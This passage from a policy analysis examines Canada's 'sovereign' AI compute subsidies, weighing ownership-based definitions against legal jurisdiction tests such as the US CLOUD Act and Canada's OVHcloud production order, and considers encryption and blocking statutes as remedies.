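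Khan and Jancik argue for a narrower definition in *Canadian AI sovereignty*, a brief for Deloitte's Future of Canada Centre. Khan has a stake in the strategy he criticizes, since he was one of its key architects, according to The Logic. He and Jancik separate two levels of protection. Under "sovereign ownership", companies owned and headquartered in Canada develop and run the system entirely within the country. Khan and Jancik reserve this level for uses such as national security and defence. "Sovereign requirements" let foreign companies take part if they meet Canadian standards, ensure that only Canadian authorities can access the data, and don't leave the country dependent on one supplier.

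They would ask of any investment whether it serves a real sovereignty interest, whether the Canadian option is competitive, and whether Canada can afford to keep it up to date. In their view, replacing the hyperscalers for general cloud computing would fail the last two tests "decisively". They would let price and performance decide for most business software, and they warn that some measures may "primarily create moats for less competitive players". Lowey describes France and Germany as examples of the regulatory route. Both use American clouds and AI models but have passed local rules to keep control.

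By this standard, the access fund is poorly targeted, because it pays the same 80% whether a company handles cancer records or writes marketing copy. The first call, for health and life sciences, comes closer to meeting the standard, because Khan and Jancik accept stronger protection for population-wide health data. But they think requirements weaker than ownership might be enough for ordinary health records.

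Khan and Jancik's narrower definition is the better guide for deciding which systems need protection from foreign power. It is a weaker argument against the fund's higher rate, which Solomon defended partly as a way to build an industry. Khan and Jancik recommend using government demand to help Canadian suppliers grow, and they don't oppose Canadian-owned compute, but they object to calling every such purchase a matter of sovereignty. The Shield Institute's proposal is strongest where a contract is meant to develop Canadian companies, and Ottawa would do better to state that aim than to rely on the word "sovereign" to justify the price.

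### Foreign chips and software

Even a provider with only Canadian shareholders buys its most important equipment abroad. Canada has no AI chipmaking industry of its own, and Khan and Jancik call fully Canadian hardware "unrealistic today and likely well into the future". A rule requiring such hardware would leave the access fund with no sovereign providers.

The SCIP guide shows how far ISED had to compromise on independence from chip suppliers. The department wants applicants to plan for significant service within about 18 months of signing an agreement and encourages them to get as many advanced GPUs as they can, while acknowledging sharp price increases and continuing supply problems. An applicant under that pressure will find it hard to choose a less proven chip for the sake of independence, or to bargain for the right to inspect a dominant supplier's code.

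Foreign suppliers therefore keep some influence over machines that a Canadian buyer owns. A vendor can stop issuing security updates or decline to renew a software licence, and its government can block the sale of replacements. The machines would keep running, but they would become less secure and fall further behind with each new generation of chips. ISED's audit rights help Canadian experts notice a dangerous firmware change, but do not require a vendor to supply the next version.

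Sean Mullin and Khan concluded in a report covered by The Logic that Canada should work with allies on hardware. They also wanted Canada to avoid depending on foreign-controlled AI models, either by supporting Cohere or by pooling computing power with other middle powers to build open-source models. Neither approach would keep all the subsidy money in Canada. When the access fund pays $800,000 of a bill from a Canadian-owned cloud, the provider will spend some of it on imported GPUs.

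## Jurisdiction: whether foreign law can reach the data

A Canadian-owned provider whose machines are all in Canada may still have to obey a US court order to disclose data. Under the US CLOUD Act, that depends on the provider's ties to the United States and its control over the data.

### From the Microsoft Ireland case to the CLOUD Act

The act grew out of a dispute over one email account. In December 2013, a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for the account's emails in a drug trafficking case. Microsoft stored the emails in Dublin. The company handed over account records it held in the United States but refused to produce the emails, arguing that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. Prosecutors answered that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States.

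An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act a month later and adopted the prosecutors' view. Investigators obtained a new warrant under the act, and the Supreme Court ended the case without deciding it.

An American court now asks two questions about a provider:

- Is the company subject to US jurisdiction? An American company is, and a foreign company that operates in the United States can be.
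- Does the company have possession, custody or control of the data? A company can control data that it doesn't store itself, for example if it can retrieve files from an affiliate's servers.

If the answer to both is yes, the provider must produce the data, whichever country it is in. Fekete and Salloum (2025), lawyers at the Canadian firm Osler, explain in *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* that investigators need a warrant for the contents of emails and files. The lawyers note that a judge must find probable cause of a crime within US jurisdiction and that the warrant must specify the data. Subscriber records require only a court order, subpoena or similar demand. A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow a warrant that would force it to break another country's law.

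The act also allows the United States to sign agreements with other governments so that police in each country can send requests directly to providers in the other. These agreements are mainly meant to speed up cross-border requests. Without one, police often rely on mutual legal assistance treaties, under which a request can take months or years. Canada and the United States have been negotiating an agreement since 2022 but had none in place as of October 2025. An agreement would give providers further grounds to challenge a warrant, but it would not make Canada's jurisdiction exclusive.

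### Three providers, two questions

The Canadian subsidiary of an American hyperscaler is the easiest case, because only the parent's control of the data is open to argument. *Data sovereignty and the CLOUD Act* (2026), a guide for businesses by the Canadian law firm BLG, lists integrated systems and shared management as signs that a US parent controls a subsidiary. A subsidiary whose cloud region runs on the parent's software, with the parent's engineers on call, would have trouble showing that it is independent.

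Microsoft has acknowledged the problem under oath. On June 10, 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said he could not, and added that it had never happened. Customers of Microsoft's Toronto region also depend on the same parent company, which is subject to the same law.

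Whether US law can reach the data is harder to judge for a Canadian telecom company with US operations. In 2025 Bell, which is planning AI data centres in British Columbia, bought Ziply Fiber, an internet provider in the American Northwest. Fekete and Salloum write that American police can serve an order on a US entity even when its foreign parent or affiliate holds the data. The court would then have to decide whether the US entity controls that data. If Ziply's employees had no access to anything in Bell's Canadian data centres, Ziply would have a good defence. Prosecutors would then need to persuade the court that it had jurisdiction over Bell itself.

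Canadian lawyers differ on how much ownership matters. BLG advises that a Canadian company "wholly owned and managed in Canada" will generally fall outside the act. Geist, in *The Catch-22 of Canadian Digital Sovereignty*, argues that large Canadian companies' deep links to the United States leave them as vulnerable to a US order as their Silicon Valley competitors. BLG's rule works for a company that does no business across the border, but BLG also says the act covers foreign companies subject to US jurisdiction. Geist's comparison probably goes too far for a telecom whose American subsidiary has no access to its Canadian systems, but it is more convincing where one technology department serves both countries.

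Jennifer Pybus, who holds a research chair in data and democracy at York University, pointed to Bell's use of chips from Groq, an American company, as another possible link. She said that Washington can get data "that a U.S. company has", according to CFJC Today's *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts* (2025). Selling a chip does not by itself give the seller access to the data processed on it. The concern would be justified if Groq also ran the machines, or could read customers' data while maintaining the machines.

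Tamarack Cloud, the invented company in Sudbury, would be the best-protected provider if a Canadian pension fund owned it and it had no offices, employees, customers or machines abroad. An American court would then have no obvious way to order it to do anything. Fekete and Salloum agree that using such a provider may be effective if the data is stored and accessible only in Canada. But they also list customers among the ties that may create foreign jurisdiction, so even one customer in Buffalo could weaken Tamarack's position.

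American investigators could still ask for Tamarack's data through the mutual legal assistance treaty, and they might well get it, but a Canadian judge would have to make the order. Most people who want Canadian jurisdiction want a Canadian court to apply Canadian law before the data leaves.

### Canada's order to OVHcloud

Canadian courts assert a similar power over data abroad. In 2022, as part of a child pornography investigation, a Quebec judge ordered the American company behind Snapchat to produce information stored in California, according to McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*.

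The dispute with OVHcloud, a French cloud company, has gone much further. On April 19, 2024, the Ontario Court of Justice issued a production order for subscriber and connection data tied to four internet addresses. According to heise online's *Canadian Court*, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) wanted the data, which was on servers in France, Britain and Australia. The court directed both OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary to hand it over, according to *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a post by a Canadian lawyer who helps companies respond to police demands.

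French law forbids OVHcloud from sharing such data except through official treaties. A breach can bring six months in prison and a fine of up to €90,000, according to Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty*. OVHcloud asked the court to withdraw the order. Justice Heather Perkins-McVey refused in a decision published in September 2025, finding that the investigation's national security nature outweighed the other concerns. She gave the company until October 27 to comply. It applied for judicial review, arguing that it would have to risk criminal liability in one country or the other.

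By August 2026, Canada was threatening to prosecute OVHcloud for failing to comply, and the company was promising to defend itself "vigorously" (Boero, 2026, *Le Canada menace d'attaquer en justice le Français OVHcloud*).

The OVHcloud case creates a risk for Canadian telecoms with American subsidiaries. Geist writes that the Canadian judge relied on OVHcloud's presence in Canada, and the order reached the parent in France as well as the local company. An American judge could use the same reasoning to order Bell to produce data from British Columbia because it does business in Washington state. Ottawa would find it awkward to object to such an order after a Canadian court had issued a similar one.

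### The standard Ottawa sets for its own data

The Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments, published a digital sovereignty framework on October 31, 2025. It defines digital sovereignty as the capacity to operate and make independent decisions "regardless of where technologies are developed, hosted, or supported" (quoted in Canadian Shield Institute, *What Canada Can Learn From Europe on Digital Sovereignty*, 2026). According to Osman's *New federal white paper aims to define digital sovereignty* (2025), the framework treats total autonomy as impossible in an interconnected world.

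The Treasury Board was much stricter about legal control. It warned that foreign courts may have jurisdiction over data even when the supplier is Canadian or the servers are in Canada. The government has full legal control only if it runs the service itself or uses a provider that operates entirely under Canadian jurisdiction. The pension fund's Tamarack would meet that standard, but a telecom with American operations might not.

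Shared Services Canada, which runs computer systems for federal departments, divides digital sovereignty into three branches. Shared Services Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), prepared to help its minister answer questions in Parliament, defines them this way:

- Data sovereignty means that data complies with national laws and stays "under the jurisdiction and control of the country".
- Operational sovereignty means keeping control of how digital services are deployed, without relying on foreign entities or facing interference from them.
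- Technological sovereignty means being able to choose technology without depending too heavily on monopolies or foreign-controlled vendors.

Operational and technological sovereignty overlap with the ownership and control test. Data sovereignty is closer to the jurisdiction test, but the note does not say that Canada's jurisdiction must be exclusive, and data can be under Canada's jurisdiction and another country's at the same time. The Government of Canada's *Digital sovereignty* (2026), a web page for the public, goes further and says Canadians' information is handled under Canadian laws, "not rules set in another country".

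Solomon has used both versions. His Montréal standard requires that sensitive data be subject to Canadian law, which a Canadian subsidiary of Microsoft could satisfy. He told the CBC in October 2025 that digital sovereignty also meant Canadian data isn't subject to foreign law, a condition no American hyperscaler can promise to meet.

### Canadian jurisdiction without exclusivity

Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, applied these standards to the access fund on December 1, 2026, five days after ISED revised it. The updated program guide, as Geist quotes it, requires "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority" and compute infrastructure that the provider operates in Canada. He says the fund does the most for technological and operational sovereignty, because the higher subsidy builds demand for domestic providers and Canadians must make the decisions.

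Geist concedes that, for data, the rule arguably meets Shared Services Canada's definition, because Canadian courts have jurisdiction over the provider. But ISED's criteria don't cover either of the two questions an American court would ask. A provider could earn the 80% rate while being subject to courts in both countries, which falls short of the Treasury Board's standard for full legal control.

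Geist is right about the law, but adding a condition against foreign jurisdiction could disqualify Canada's big telecoms, which have the money to build at scale. It would also penalize Canadian providers for expanding abroad, even though ISED wants them to grow. Tamarack's customers, for example, could lose their higher subsidy if Tamarack opened an office in Chicago. The Treasury Board was writing about government records, and a start-up training a model on public web pages has little need for the same protection.

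The label "sovereign compute provider" is hard to defend because a clinic that sees it on a federal list could reasonably assume that only Canadian courts can demand its patients' records. ISED could easily correct that impression by requiring providers to disclose their foreign offices, affiliates and customers, and who outside Canada can access the data.

### How often foreign authorities obtain the data

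Fekete and Salloum think Canadians exaggerate the danger. They write that there are "no documented cases" of a foreign government or police force gaining access to Canadian enterprises' cloud data. They also cite major providers' transparency reports, which count government requests. From the global numbers, they conclude that disclosure of business customers' content stored outside the United States is "very low", but they give no rate or count.

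They add that the CLOUD Act created no surveillance powers, does not allow bulk collection and applies only to criminal investigations, which rarely involve trade secrets. Solomon similarly told the CBC that American authorities need a warrant for "a very specific kind of data, one time".

This is good evidence that American police do not routinely use the CLOUD Act to collect Canadian companies' files. For a start-up that makes inventory software, the legal risk is probably smaller than the risk of a stolen password.

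The evidence is much weaker for Canada. Fekete and Salloum acknowledge that the reports do not typically cover requests for data stored there. Their conclusion is also limited to the content of business accounts and does not cover subscriber and connection records, which are what the RCMP wanted from OVHcloud.

Secrecy is a bigger problem. As it prepared to buy protected cloud services in 2018, the Government of Canada warned in a white paper on cloud data that some foreign laws allow disclosure without notice to Ottawa. It named the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs American intelligence gathering, as the primary risk to data sovereignty. The court that oversees FISA can forbid a provider to tell its customer about an order, so a lack of documented cases is weak evidence that there have been few. The safeguards that Fekete and Salloum describe apply to criminal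 warrants, so they don't address the concern about FISA.

Past disclosures also cannot show what the US government would do in a serious dispute with Canada. A low disclosure rate is reassuring for ordinary commercial data but less useful to a defence contractor, for whom one disclosure could do lasting damage.

### Customer-held encryption keys

Encryption can limit a provider's control of the data, so it can help even when the provider is American. *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), a report on Canadian cloud policy by the Washington think tank ITIF, says that a foreign government cannot compel a provider to turn over data the provider has no technical means of accessing. Fekete and Salloum note that the CLOUD Act neither requires providers to decrypt data nor stops them from letting customers hold the encryption keys.

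This protects stored files well, but AI compute is used to process data. Ottawa's white paper from around 2018 pointed out that an application has to decrypt data before processing it, which leaves a readable copy in the cloud for a time. Suppose a start-up rents GPUs for three weeks to train a model on hospital scans. It can keep the scans encrypted on disk, but the GPUs need readable data throughout the run. If the provider can inspect its machines' memory, the start-up's encryption keys offer little protection during those weeks.

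Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The hardware processes data in an isolated space that the cloud provider cannot see into. A start-up that can use it should probably do so, whoever owns the cloud. The start-up would still rely on the chip's designer, usually an American company, to have built the isolation properly.

### Providers without American ties

Choosing a provider with no American ties avoids the question of control, because the US court lacks jurisdiction over the company. Geist sees a catch-22 in this approach. Smaller companies may be able to stay out of the United States, but they lack the resources to build a robust competitor to the hyperscalers, and the larger companies that have those resources also have American links.

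Experience elsewhere supports his concern about resources. Europe launched Gaia-X in 2019 to reduce its reliance on foreign clouds. Fekete and Salloum report that it had not been widely adopted after six years and billions of euros. British Columbia once required public bodies to keep personal information in Canada, but removed the strictest parts of that rule in 2021 so that these bodies could "use modern tools".

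The catch-22 may be less severe for the access fund. A general-purpose cloud needs hundreds of services, but a company that rents out GPUs needs far fewer. The fund's 80% rate also gives small providers customers they might not otherwise win. Security is still expensive, and a hospital gains little by keeping its data beyond the reach of American courts if its provider can't protect that data from hackers.

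ITIF would limit strict requirements to defence, intelligence and a small set of highly sensitive government systems. Requiring freedom from foreign jurisdiction is sensible for these systems because the government can pay for a dedicated service and does not need the provider to compete for U.S. customers.

### A Canadian blocking statute

Geist's preferred remedy is for Ottawa to modernize its privacy and data rules, with penalties serious enough to make them a "blocking statute", a law that forbids a company to comply with a foreign demand. A provider facing a US order could then show the court that complying would bring heavy penalties in Canada, and the judge might narrow the order. This could protect customers of both American and Canadian providers. Geist also asks why Canadians are so anxious to have Canadian law apply to their data when it currently protects that data so poorly.

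France had a blocking statute with criminal penalties, but the Ontario judge still refused to withdraw the order requiring OVHcloud to hand over data. More than two years after the order was issued, OVHcloud was still refusing to comply. A blocking statute may not stop a determined court, but it gives a provider a reason to resist and can make a demand slow and expensive to enforce. Much of the burden falls on the provider, which faces punishment whichever law it obeys.

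The U.S. government is already pushing back against foreign measures of this kind. EconoTimes (2026), summarizing a Reuters report, says that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in a memo dated November 23, 2026 to challenge objections to the CLOUD Act. Rubio argued that other countries were using concerns about the law to justify policies that could disadvantage American technology companies. His examples included France's security certification for cloud providers and a proposed European Union law.

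A Canadian blocking statute would probably draw the same response, and it could complicate the talks on a CLOUD Act agreement, which would let American police send requests directly to Canadian providers. The statute could forbid those providers to answer unless Parliament wrote in an exception.
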